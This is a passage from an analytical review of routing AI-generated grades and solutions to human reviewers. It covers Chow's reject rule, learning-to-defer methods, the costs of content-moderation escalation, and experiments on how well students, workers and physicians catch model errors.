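
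The researchers compare their result with grading from expert transcripts and conclude that reviewing fewer than 5% of solutions did about as well as having experts read every page. But the two figures come from different students. Ordinary grading with GPT-5.1 as the recogniser scored 61.99% on the 513 solutions and 66.87% on the 821 test solutions, so the test solutions were easier, at least for that recogniser. Grading from expert transcripts of the test set might have scored well above 74.46%, and making those transcripts would settle the question.

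### Undeserved full marks

The group rechecked only solutions that had lost points. It chose these because, in its experience, misreadings mostly cause unfair deductions, and because only a minority of solutions lose points, which keeps the workload down. This approach does not correct full marks given by mistake.

The researchers do not count these cases, but their figures allow an estimate. On the same reading of "accuracy" as before, the experts found mistakes in 231 test solutions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 196 solutions went to regrading. If those were all the solutions that had lost points, as the description of the workflow suggests, the first round took points from 35 fewer solutions than the experts did. The first round and the experts disagreed about whether 123 solutions contained a mistake. So, on these numbers, 44 sound solutions lost points and 79 faulty ones lost none.

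No later step could correct the 79 undeserved full marks, which made up at least seven in ten of the 111 binary disagreements that remained after regrading. If the detector cleared some solutions before regrading, more than 196 had lost points and there were fewer undeserved full marks. The same calculation for GPT-5.1 gives 67 of the remaining 110 disagreements.

Misreadings can also raise marks. In tests by Levine and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash ticked rubric items that the instructors had left unticked 2.5 times as often as it missed items they had ticked. It sometimes invented a correct answer when the handwriting was hard to read. Gemini was given the reference solution before it read the student's work, and the Georgia Tech recogniser is not, so the problem may be milder there.

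Asking students to check their grades would not help much in finding wrong solutions that received full marks, because students have little reason to report marks they did not earn. They have more reason to report lost marks. In *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026), three of 61 exams would have received a worse grade from the machine, and the students caught all three when they reviewed their results. The teaching assistant could regrade a small random sample of the full-mark solutions, which would take little time and would at least give an estimate of how many are wrong.

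### What the assistant could have fixed

Before regrading, 247 of the 821 grades in the Gemini 2.5 Pro trial differed from the experts' points. The teaching assistant saw only 27 solutions, so at most 11% of the wrong grades reached a person. With GPT-5.1, at most 13% did. The small review load is therefore a poor measure of how many grades needed correcting.

The appendix identifies the reviewer as the course's doctoral teaching assistant but gives no separate score for the 27 escalated solutions, so there is no fix rate for them. It also doesn't say whether the assistant worked from the original page or saw the model's grade first, which could have swayed the decision. A few doctoral experts supplied the reference grades. If the assistant was one of them, agreement with those grades on the escalated cases would be close to automatic.

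The only measurement of a human grader comes from the other part of the data, where a graduate teaching assistant's course grades matched the experts' exact points on 417 of the 513 solutions (81.29%). That is better than any of the models but still leaves 96 disagreements. The graduate agreed with the experts on whether there was a mistake in 429 solutions, including those 417. GPT-5.1, working from the corrected transcripts, agreed on whether there was a mistake in 459 solutions but on the exact points in only 382. The researchers suspect that the graduate let minor flaws pass. An assistant like this would be most useful for deciding how many points to deduct for a known mistake, but the routing rule has the assistant decide whether a mistake is real.

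To interpret the score of 81.29%, it would also help to know how closely two experts would agree with each other. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), two faculty members independently regraded all 291 criteria in the test set, which gives a human baseline on the same material. A similar exercise could be done with the Georgia Tech data, since the release in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW Dataset* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the students' pages, the rubrics and the grading records.

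The review load also excludes preparation. Before the assistant received any of the 27 solutions, experts corrected 513 transcripts and wrote a reference solution and a rubric for each of the 62 problems. For a single class, most of the human work would come before any escalation, but a course could reuse this material every year, which would reduce the work per solution.

### Stated confidence as a reason to escalate

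The routing rule relies on a model giving low confidence when its grade is likely to be wrong. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this on typed science answers. Seven open-weight models decided whether each answer met a rubric item and rated their own confidence from 1 to 10.

A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the grades it gives with 80% confidence are right. It sorts well if right grades tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Routing depends mainly on sorting, because a person can catch wrong grades only if they rank near the bottom in confidence. The usual measure of sorting is the probability that a randomly chosen right grade has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The best model averaged 0.668, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

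Stated confidence was still the best calibrated of the three signals tested, with an average gap of 0.166 between confidence and accuracy. Agreement among five runs, the kind of signal Cai and colleagues used to select problems for review, had a gap of 0.229. The five runs were unanimous 89.5% of the time, although roughly a quarter of the grades were wrong.

If at most 5% of the automated grades were allowed to be wrong, only about 11% to 20% of grades could be automated in the best runs, and people would have to do the rest. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) automated a larger share in *CHiL(L)Grader* by adjusting the model's confidence after training. Their system graded 35–65% of short answers at what they count as expert level and left the others to teachers. Levine and colleagues also cite a calculus exam in which a confidence-based system needed manual review of 70% of the items.

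These review loads are 10 to 25 times the 3.3% at Georgia Tech. The tasks differ, and the open-weight models are weaker than current ones, so a better grader could need less help. But the other systems set a quality target for the grades that no person would review, and the Georgia Tech workflow did not. After regrading, about a quarter of the Georgia Tech grades still differed from the points the experts gave.

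Setting a target requires graded examples. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier scheme, built on smaller language models, that chose its confidence cut-off on a development set to limit errors in the automated grades. The 513 solutions with expert grades could have served this purpose. If the detector had given a confidence score instead of the "uncertain" label, the researchers could have worked out how many solutions the assistant must review for a given error rate. The acceptable error rate depends on how serious a wrong grade is compared with spending a few minutes of the assistant's time.

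## Theory: when handing a case to a person pays

A system should hand a case to a person when the probability of an error, times the harm that a review would avert, exceeds the value of the reviewer's time. In grading, this means weighing the risk of a wrong grade against a few minutes of an assistant's time.

### The escalation threshold

Let q be the probability that a particular solution is wrong, given the information available to the system. Let H be the harm if a wrong solution is released, and k the effort of a review, measured in the same units. Releasing the solution without review has an expected harm of qH. If the reviewer corrects every error and never damages a right answer, a review prevents that harm and takes effort k, so handing the case over is worthwhile when q > k/H. For example, if an instructor spends three minutes on a review and expects a wrong answer key to lead to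 thirty minutes of emails and regrading, the instructor should review every solution with more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

C. K. Chow studied this problem in the 1950s for machines that read characters and could decline to read unclear ones. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for declining and relates the number of errors to the number of rejected cases. The relation is useful because it needs no answer key. If a machine rejects cases with more than a 10% chance of error and that threshold is lowered slightly, about a tenth of the newly rejected cases would have been errors, so errors among the accepted cases fall by that number. Adding up such steps gives the error rate that remains at any threshold, provided the probabilities are right.

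*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in modern form. The machine rejects a case when the probability that its best answer is correct is at most one minus the cost of rejection, measured as a fraction of the harm of an error. That cost may differ from case to case. The system doesn't need exact probabilities to apply the rule, only to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a cost of 0.2, it makes no difference whether the best answer has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

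Real reviewers miss errors and sometimes introduce them. Let c be the fix rate, here the chance that a review corrects a wrong solution, and d the chance that it spoils a right one. After a review, the solution is wrong with probability q(1 − c) + (1 − q)d, so escalation pays when

[qc − (1 − q)d] H > k, or equivalently q > (k/H + d) / (c + d)

For the instructor above, k/H is 0.1. With c at 0.8 and d at 0.02, the threshold rises from 10% to 14.6%. With a weaker reviewer, at c = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the threshold is 33%. If the fix rate c is below k/H, no case is worth sending, however likely the solution is to be wrong.

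### Learning to defer

Chow's rule uses only the solver's chance of error. In the field called learning to defer, the router, which is the program that decides who handles a case, also models when the person errs. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces this approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and its standard training method to Mozannar and Sontag (2020). If reviews are free and all errors do equal harm, the best router hands over a case when the person is more likely than the solver to be right.

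The inequality above is the same rule with the cost of review included. A reviewer who starts from the solver's answer is right with probability qc + (1 − q)(1 − d), compared with 1 − q for the solver alone, and the difference is the expression in square brackets. Learning to defer means estimating that difference for each case. If the solver is right on 60% of one kind of amplifier problem and the teaching assistant on 55%, a router that uses only the solver's uncertainty will send those problems to the assistant and lower the accuracy.

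To train such a router, researchers need examples with both the correct answer and the reviewer's answer. The model has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer". Training raises the score of the correct answer on every example, and raises the score of "defer" as well whenever the reviewer was right. Afterwards the highest score decides. (Training minimises a smooth substitute for the number of errors, since the number itself changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag showed that their substitute leads to the best rule in the ideal case.)

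Reviewers are often valuable because they have information the solver lacks, but routers have the most trouble with these cases. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that a router without access to the person's extra information can only use the person's average accuracy over it. Suppose an instructor has a clearer print of half the figures in a problem set, and is right 98% of the time on those and 50% on the rest, for an average of 74%. If the solver is right 80% of the time on both halves, the router will leave every figure to the solver, and the accuracy will be 80%. Sending the instructor only the figures with a clearer print would raise it to 89%. Nalisnick and colleagues also note that a router that could predict the person's answers in full detail would make the person unnecessary.

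Doubt can also come from the question itself. An illegible resistor value leaves the solver unsure, but the reviewer can't read it either. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected loss on a case into a part that a better judge could remove and a part that nobody could. Escalation is worthwhile only when the removable part exceeds the cost of a review. When the unremovable part is large, the system should decline to answer or ask for clarification. Routing on low confidence alone doesn't separate the two parts, so it wastes reviews on cases that reviewers can't fix.

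Their method needs several independent labels for each example, because disagreement among people reveals ambiguity. It also assumes that the reviewer is never worse than the solver. In some of their experiments the method did not improve much on simpler routing, and they expect the same result wherever hard cases and ambiguous cases mostly overlap.

### Review load and final accuracy

A routing rule for single cases does not show how much work a whole problem set will leave. For that, let p be the share of solutions that are wrong. (In the formula for retries, p stood for the share that are right.) Let r be the share of wrong solutions that the check flags and f the share of right solutions that it flags by mistake. Then

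review load = p·r + (1 − p)·f

The first term counts real errors and the second counts false alarms. For the circuit trial's 66 testable problems, the formula gives 11/66 + 2/66, or 13 of the 66 cases flagged. If the check cannot test a share u of the problems and a person must look at all of those, the load becomes u + (1 − u)[p·r + (1 − p)·f]. For all 83 problems, this gives the 30 cases (36%) counted earlier.

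Final accuracy follows in the same way. The right solutions stay right unless the check flags them and the reviewer spoils them, and the wrong ones become right if the check flags them and the reviewer fixes them:

final accuracy = (1 − p)(1 − f·d) + p·r·c

With p = 0.20, r = 0.90, f = 0.05, c = 0.80 and d = 0.02, the solver gets 200 of 1,000 problems wrong. The check flags 180 of these along with 40 correct solutions, so the reviewer receives 220 cases. The reviewer fixes 144 of the wrong solutions and spoils about one of the correct ones. Final accuracy is 94.3%.

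A reviewer who fixed every error they received would raise this only to 97.9%, because 20 silent errors would never reach them. Perfect repairs would still add more right answers in this example than a check that caught every error (36 rather than 16).

Now suppose that a better solver arrives, with p = 0.02, and nothing else changes.

| Per 1,000 problems | p = 0.20 | p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions flagged | 180 | 18 |
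| False alarms | 40 | 49 |
| Cases for the reviewer | 220 | 67 |
| Share of those that are wrong | 82% | 27% |
| Silent errors | 20 | 2 |
| Right answers before review | 800 | 980 |
| Right answers after review | 943 | 993 |

The errors fall by nine tenths, but the reviewer's load falls by only about two thirds, because false alarms come from right solutions and there are now more of those. The reviewer now does five reviews for each extra right answer, up from one and a half. That is still worth the time for the instructor with a threshold of 14.6%, but once the solver's error rate falls below about 0.9%, the instructor would do better to ignore the flags.

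A weak reviewer reaches that point sooner and can make the results worse. With c at 0.5 and d at 0.2, reviewing the 67 cases would fix nine wrong solutions and spoil about ten right ones. Experiments on reviewers have to settle whether real reviewers are that weak, but the formula shows why a reviewer who was useful with last year's solver may not be useful with this year's.

The calculation holds r and f fixed, but r may fall as the solver improves. A better solver probably stops making the easy mistakes first, and the remaining errors may be the ones the check is bad at catching. The false-alarm rate, f, is easier to improve. Rewriting the simulator file cleared both false alarms in the circuit trial, and any second automated test of the flagged cases would help in the same way.

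### When agreement proves little

Two matching answers are good evidence of correctness only if the solver and the check rarely make the same mistake. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of problems, independently, and two wrong answers match one time in ten. They agree on the right answer in 64% of problems and on a wrong answer in 0.4%, so about 0.6% of matching answers are wrong.

Now suppose the solver and the check both work from the same written description of the figure, and in 5% of problems that description is wrong and leads both to the same wrong answer. If each still has an overall error rate of 20%, about 7% of matching answers are wrong, more than ten times the share before. The error on P 8.4-1 in the circuit trial was of this kind. Measuring the accuracy of the solver and the check separately would not reveal the problem, because neither has become less accurate.

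Models can share tendencies as well as inputs. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran 37 open-weight models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku and school mathematics to factual questions. They then had models judge their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from different families.

The benefit, called "verifier gain", is the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the solver's accuracy. In the worked example with p = 0.20, the check passes 760 right solutions and 20 wrong ones, so 97.4% of the accepted solutions are right and the gain is 17.4 points. Unlimited retries would achieve the same gain.

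The gain was smallest when models checked themselves and largest when they checked models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept a wrong answer from themselves or their own family. Across families this tendency fell slightly. Lu and colleagues also found that the more similar the text of two models' solutions was, the more often one model accepted the other's errors, even between families.

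Part of this may be due to difficulty. A strong model's wrong answers come mostly from hard problems, which are also hard on a second look, while the cross-family comparison includes plenty of easy mistakes by weak models. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and are now old, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. The direction probably will, since a model that rechecks its work while solving plausibly leaves few errors that a separate round of self-checking would catch. The newer reasoning models in the study did this in 96% of solutions for the Qwen3 family and 73% for DeepSeek, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

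The gains also depended on the subject and were largest for mathematical and logical problems. Checking a finished Sudoku, for example, is far easier than solving it. For factual questions, however, a model needs much the same knowledge to check an answer as to give one.

In all these tests the checker received the problem as text, so they don't measure what happens when both models rely on the same misread figure. Switching to another company's model won't correct the misreading. For circuit problems, the checker therefore needs to read the figure independently, and this matters more than using a different model family.

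### Limited hours and more than one reviewer

An assistant with five hours a week may not have time to review every case that meets the threshold. The best policy is then to rank the cases by the harm a review would avert, [qc − (1 − q)d]H, and review them in that order until time runs out. If some reviews take much longer than others, ranking by harm averted per minute comes close to the best result. The cost k is needed only to decide whether to stop early. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an earlier version by Pietraszek, which minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of rejected cases below a set limit.

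Putting the flagged cases in a good order helps proportionally more when the solver is better. At p = 0.20, an assistant with time for 100 of the 220 flagged cases gains about 65 right answers by taking them at random and 80 if all the real errors come first. At p = 0.02, with time for 18 of the 67, the gains are about 4 and 14. The system also needs a policy for flagged cases that nobody reviews. It can withhold those answers or release them with a warning.

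With several reviewers, the system adds the price of each person's time to the harm of the errors they would leave, and compares the expected totals. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) write this as a single loss. If the solver answers, the loss is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one. If reviewer j takes the case, the loss is a cost c_j that can depend on the case. They prove that, under stated conditions, certain smooth substitutes for this loss lead to the best assignment. A professor who is slightly more accurate on average than a teaching assistant but costs four times as much per hour would receive only the cases where the difference in accuracy is large.

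Training such a router takes a lot of data. In the image-labelling tests in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025), the trained routers used between 8,000 and 50,000 labelled examples from each reviewer, which is more than any course has. Bary and colleagues instead use conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a list of plausible answers.

The method starts with a set of problems whose answers are known. For each one, it uses the model's scores to compute how unlikely the true answer looked, and it finds the cut-off that covers, say, 95% of these values. For a new problem, it lists every answer within the cut-off. If the new problems are like the old ones, at least 95% of the lists will contain the true answer. If a list has only one answer, that answer goes out without review. A longer list goes to the reviewer with the best record of telling those answers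 apart, who may not be the most accurate reviewer overall. For example, if the list for a circuit is "8 V or −8 V", the case should go to the reviewer who is best at polarity.

The 95% guarantee is an average over all lists, including the long ones. If only half the problems produce a single answer, up to 10% of those answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover the reviewer's own errors, and it no longer holds when an instructor switches to a textbook with different figures.

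On two image datasets, the method matched trained routers in some comparisons while using up to 91.3% fewer labels per reviewer, though the reviewers for one dataset (photographs of skin lesions) were synthetic. Trained routers can do better when data is plentiful. Image labels also come from a fixed list, whereas for a circuit problem that asks for three complex currents, someone would have to generate candidate answers first.

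### Cost-aware escalation in content moderation

Content moderation is a good test of the threshold because companies can put a price on both errors and reviews. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, used language models to decide whether texts and videos broke a policy. A small statistical model then estimated the chance that each decision was right. Its inputs were the probabilities the language model gave to each answer, the language model's stated confidence, and whether its output noted missing evidence or an unclear policy. Decisions went to a person if their estimated chance of being right fell below a cut-off.

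They priced a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. On the texts, where each test set contained 150 wrong decisions, trusting every decision cost $127. With GPT-4o-mini as the moderator, the best simple measure of doubt escalated 331 decisions at a published cost of $132, $5 more than trusting every decision. The new score escalated 148 at a cost of $38.

That last figure cannot be the total cost. If 150 errors cost $127, one error costs about $0.85 and one review about $0.54, so 148 reviews alone cost about $80. The published formula adds the cost of every missed error and also subtracts the cost of every caught one, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. Working back from the published figures, the score caught about 100 of the 150 errors, and the plain total of reviews and missed errors can be recomputed from that.

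| Moderation model | Decisions escalated | Published cost | Reviews plus missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, never escalating | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 148 | $38 | about $123 |
| GPT-4o | 151 | $51 | about $130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 227 | $77 | about $163 |

On this plain account, three of the seven models tested on texts cost within a few dollars of what never escalating would cost, and the other four cost roughly $15 to $40 more. Chow's rule implies something like this result. If a review costs 64% as much as an error, only decisions with more than a 64% chance of being wrong are worth escalating, and few decisions are that likely to be wrong. The double credit lowers the threshold to 32%.

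The new score still looks good. The simple measure's plain total for GPT-4o-mini would be about $219, so better estimates of doubt saved nearly $100. If an error cost ten times as much as a review, escalating the same 148 decisions would cut the total by more than half. Results on videos were more mixed. With Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, simple measures sent 54% of the decisions to people and, even with the double credit, cost $80, compared with $42 for no escalation. All totals assume that the reviewer is always right.

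### Ordering a relabelling queue

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* tests an order for reviewing cases rather than a threshold for handing them over. The two datasets pair English sentences with logical formulas. A manual audit found that about 42% of the formulas in each sample were wrong. After the judging model gave its verdicts and proposed rewrites, a simulated reviewer went through the malformed outputs first, then the cases marked "?", then "no", and finally "yes".

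With Gemma, the best of three judging models, the reviewer had to look at about 20% of the FOLIO entries and 5% of the MALLS entries before 90% of the formulas were right. Going through the original entries in random order would have meant looking at 76% of them.

Some of that saving came from the model's rewrites as well as from the ordering. The MALLS sample has 100 entries, so reviewing 5% of them can fix at most five. At least 85 formulas must therefore have been right before the reviewer began, compared with 58 in the original data, and the increase came from the rewrites. Similarly, the rewrites raised accuracy on FOLIO from 57.5% to at least 70%. A fairer baseline for the ordering is a random review of formulas that the model wrote afresh, which required checking 61% of them on FOLIO and 29% on MALLS. Combining the model's verdicts with its rewrites of existing formulas still required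 much less review.

The simulated reviewer corrects every entry at first sight. The two auditors had both studied logic, but in 9.1% of FOLIO cases and 7% of MALLS cases they initially disagreed about whether the original formula was correct. A real reviewer would need to check more than 20% of the entries to reach the target, or might not reach it at all.

The judge said "yes" to around half the entries, and more than 97% of those formulas were right. The order depends on the judge rarely rejecting a correct formula. Gemma rejected about 3% of the correct formulas on FOLIO. On a third dataset, where every formula was already correct, the rewrites made up to 5% of them wrong, which is another case of the better solver problem. The researchers recommend testing the judge on a small sample before using it on new data.

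### Costs, confidence and reviewers that change

Calculating the threshold requires H and k, and few systems have good values for either. Bachar and colleagues estimated the harm of an error from the customers a company might lose, and used one figure for all errors. They acknowledge that real costs vary with the severity of the error and the expertise of the reviewer. For an instructor, a wrong sign does much more harm in an exam key than in an optional exercise. Still, a rough ratio of the two is often enough, because a solution with a 50% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing whether the threshold is 10% or 30%.

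Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that a single threshold is inferior when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. Suppose a solver gives 90% confidence on both resistor networks and amplifiers, but is right on 95% of the resistor networks and 70% of the amplifiers. The stated chance of error is 10% for both, so a threshold of 14.6% releases every solution, including the amplifier solutions that are wrong 30% of the time. Separate thresholds would fix this, but setting them requires enough checked solutions of each type.

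Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly identified 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. An increase in this kind of mistake corresponds to a higher d. If an instructor's d rises from 0.02 to 0.10 over an afternoon while c stays at 0.8, the threshold rises from 14.6% to 22%, and the system should send fewer cases.

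Their router learns how a reviewer's accuracy changes over a session and also receives the reviewer's recent results. In tests using accuracy curves from three people who had labelled images, it raised the combined accuracy of person and model by 0.9 to 3.3 points over a router that ignored time. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the people's actual answers, but the smallest was too uncertain to count as an improvement. Most of the benefit came from the learned pattern, since withholding the recent results lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. It is less clear how common such changes are. In the image data, Mou and colleagues identify nine of the 2,571 annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten points from the first half of a session to the second.

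The pool of assistants can also change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for this setting. It learns only from the option it chose, because nobody finds out what the others would have answered, and it occasionally picks an option at random to keep learning. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected excess loss over the best fixed rule grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3) after T cases. The upper limit on the excess per case therefore halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold, which is slow for a course with 83 problems.

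Even this method requires someone to find out whether the chosen answer was right, and most escalation systems do that only for the cases a person reviews. A router that has stopped sending cases to a tired assistant receives no data showing that the assistant has recovered. Estimating r, the share of errors that the check catches, also requires random audits of the solutions that passed.

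## Experiments on reviewers: can people find and fix the error?

The escalation threshold depends on how often reviewers fix a wrong solution and how often they make a right one wrong. Only experiments with people can measure those rates. To fix an error, a reviewer must first notice it and then correct it, two steps that the formulas combine.

### Exam questions about ChatGPT's mistakes

Talkington and Molzahn (2025, *VArsity*) gave students a ChatGPT solution in an exam for a power-systems course at Georgia Tech and asked them to identify its errors, explain them and supply a correct solution. Most of the students were final-year undergraduates or first-year graduate students. In autumn 2023 the solution came from GPT-4, and 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of the errors. In spring 2025 it came from o1, an early reasoning model, and 11 of 30 students found all three errors, while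 seven found none.

The 2025 problem concerned reactive power, which flows back and forth between a source and a load without doing work. The load's demand for reactive power varies between −36 and 60 units. An inductor that is always connected adds a fixed amount to that demand, and a capacitor on a switch can subtract another fixed amount. The designer chooses the two amounts to minimize the largest amount the source must supply or absorb.

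o1 chose amounts that cancel the demand exactly at both ends of the range. That leaves 48 units uncancelled when the demand is 12. It is better to cancel the demand a quarter and three quarters of the way along, at −12 and 36, because then the remainder never exceeds 24. The worst power factor, a measure of efficiency with a maximum of 1, is 0.90 for the better design and about 0.72 for o1's. Most of o1's arithmetic was correct, and it asserted that nobody could do better with these components.

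Chen and colleagues hand optimisation problems like this one to a human reviewer, who then faces the kind of error that these students found hard. One student worked through the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer and did not know how to proceed.

The results for repair look different from those for finding.

| | 2023, GPT-4 (28 students) | 2025, o1 (30 students) |
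|---|---|---|
| Found all the errors (2023: or nearly all) | 21 (75%) | 11 (37%) |
| Gave a fully correct solution | 10 (36%) | 8 (27%) |

Another seven students in 2025 corrected the key errors with minor flaws, which brings the total to half the class. The share of students with a fully correct solution fell, but in classes this small the drop could be due to chance. In 2023, at least 11 of the students who found nearly every error could not produce a fully correct solution. In 2025, only two students corrected nothing, so at least five of the seven who found no errors still got part of the solution right, presumably by working it out themselves.

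These were exam questions, not a randomised comparison. The circuits, the students and the standard for finding errors all differed between the two years. If finding two of the three counts as "nearly all", the 2025 figure rises to 16 of 30. GPT-4's solution had about a dozen errors, some glaring, such as a reactance a thousand times too large. In both years the students knew that the solution contained errors, whereas a reviewer usually does not know this. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, solved both problems essentially correctly, so a reviewer would have had little to find.

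### Judging solutions that may be right

In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four multiple-choice physics questions, each with GPT-5.1's answer and a short rationale. Two answers were right and two were wrong, and the researchers did not tell the students which.

The students rejected the wrong answers 94.7% and 89.5% of the time, but they also rejected the right ones 10.5% and 31.6% of the time. The paper's results section describes them as worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but its discussion describes the opposite. The counts support the discussion, since students accepted a wrong answer in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). A single question about electricity accounts for 12 of those 16, so the gap might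 not appear with different questions.

Students who used AI more often were less accurate in their judgements, with a rank correlation of −0.36. This may partly reflect weaker knowledge of physics rather than too much trust in the model, because the accuracy score covers all four questions and most of the mistakes were rejections of right answers. Most confidence ratings were high whether or not the judgement was correct, so they were no guide to accuracy.

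A reviewer who rejects a right answer and tries to repair it may arrive back at the same result, but the attempt takes time. In the theory's example of a better solver, the reviewer received 18 wrong solutions and 49 right ones. At these students' rates, the reviewer would try to repair roughly 17 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones.

Reviewers would probably do worse on harder questions. The questions here came from standard tests of basic concepts, and in the digital-logic study by Thota and colleagues, students usually accepted the wrong answers to the hardest questions.

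A course at Penn State Brandywine gave similar results. In *Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions*, Rape (2026) had 24 students critique some AI solutions and solve other problems themselves in exams. Each exam had two versions, with the topics for critique and problem-solving swapped. Students averaged 21.15 out of 25 on the critiques and 19.1 on the ordinary problems. The exception was a stress problem whose AI solution Rape judged to be fundamentally flawed. Students averaged 18 for critiquing that solution and 21.25 for solving the problem themselves. With 12 students on each version, these results are only suggestive, and Rape presents the study as work in progress. Rape also noticed that students who cannot start a problem can still say something useful about a finished solution. A high critique mark is therefore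 weak evidence that a student could fix the solution.

### Slips, concepts and effort

Experiments with larger samples come from outside engineering. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) randomised 2,784 online workers who checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which were wrong and how.

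The workers corrected 82% of the wrong digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who did not know the difference between two accounting methods, and only 21% of the workers handled it correctly. Each worker saw only ten tables, so these rates depend heavily on a few examples. Still, a lack of subject knowledge evidently leads reviewers both to fail to correct errors and to mishandle correct suggestions.

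Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The extra work made the first group more reluctant to object. They rejected fewer suggestions, both incorrect and correct, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). Where a missed error does more harm than a wasted review, it would make sense to let the reviewer mark a solution as wrong first and repair it later, or pass it to somebody else.

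Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect on accuracy, and neither did starting the session with three wrong suggestions to put people on their guard. Workers who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts, mainly because they overlooked fewer errors.

Large errors are easier to spot than small ones, but experts miss many large ones too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They detected 29% of planted errors of two points, 41% of those of three points and 55% of those of four points.

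*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. This may partly explain why GPT-4's exam solution was easier to fault than o1's. A better model writes a more consistent derivation even when the starting assumption is wrong, so the reviewer has less warning of the error.

### Automation bias in experts

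The people in these studies were students and online workers. The best experiments on whether professionals resist wrong advice come from medicine.

The most direct test with a language model is a randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, diagnosed six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. After adjustment, those doctors scored 14.0 percentage points lower than the others on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and their first-choice diagnosis was right 18.3 percentage points less often. If the whole drop in correct first-choice diagnoses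 came from the three altered cases, the drop on those cases was about 37 points.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 hospital clinicians on patients with acute breathing failure, both with and without AI. The AI was a conventional classifier that scored each of three possible causes from 0 to 100. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes older work in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The radiologists' experience influenced the results. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compared clinicians' accuracy when a decision aid was right and when it was wrong.

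| Reviewers | Accuracy in the comparison condition | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI-trained doctors | 90.5% (advice without planted errors) | 76.1% (three of six cases altered) |
| Hospital clinicians | 62% (no advice) | 50% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% (right advice) | 45.5% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% (right advice) | 19.8% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5% (right advice) | 40.0% |

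Only the hospital clinicians' row isolates the harm of bad advice, which is 12 points. In the other rows, people in the comparison condition received good advice, so part of each gap comes from losing that help. The radiologists' figures are also extreme because the experimenters made the first ten suggestions all correct to build trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, and the table is consistent with this. Experience reduced the effect among radiologists but did not remove it.

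### A fix rate and a spoil rate for doctors

None of these trials gives the two rates that the escalation formula needs, but one study nearly does. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (August 2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations to medical sources and could change their own. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

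Working with the model appears to have clearly helped the physicians, but the result looks worse as a test of how well they reviewed its answers. The published counts imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), more often than the physicians were with its help.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right (644)** | 577 | 67 |
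| **Model wrong (92)** | 31 | 61 |

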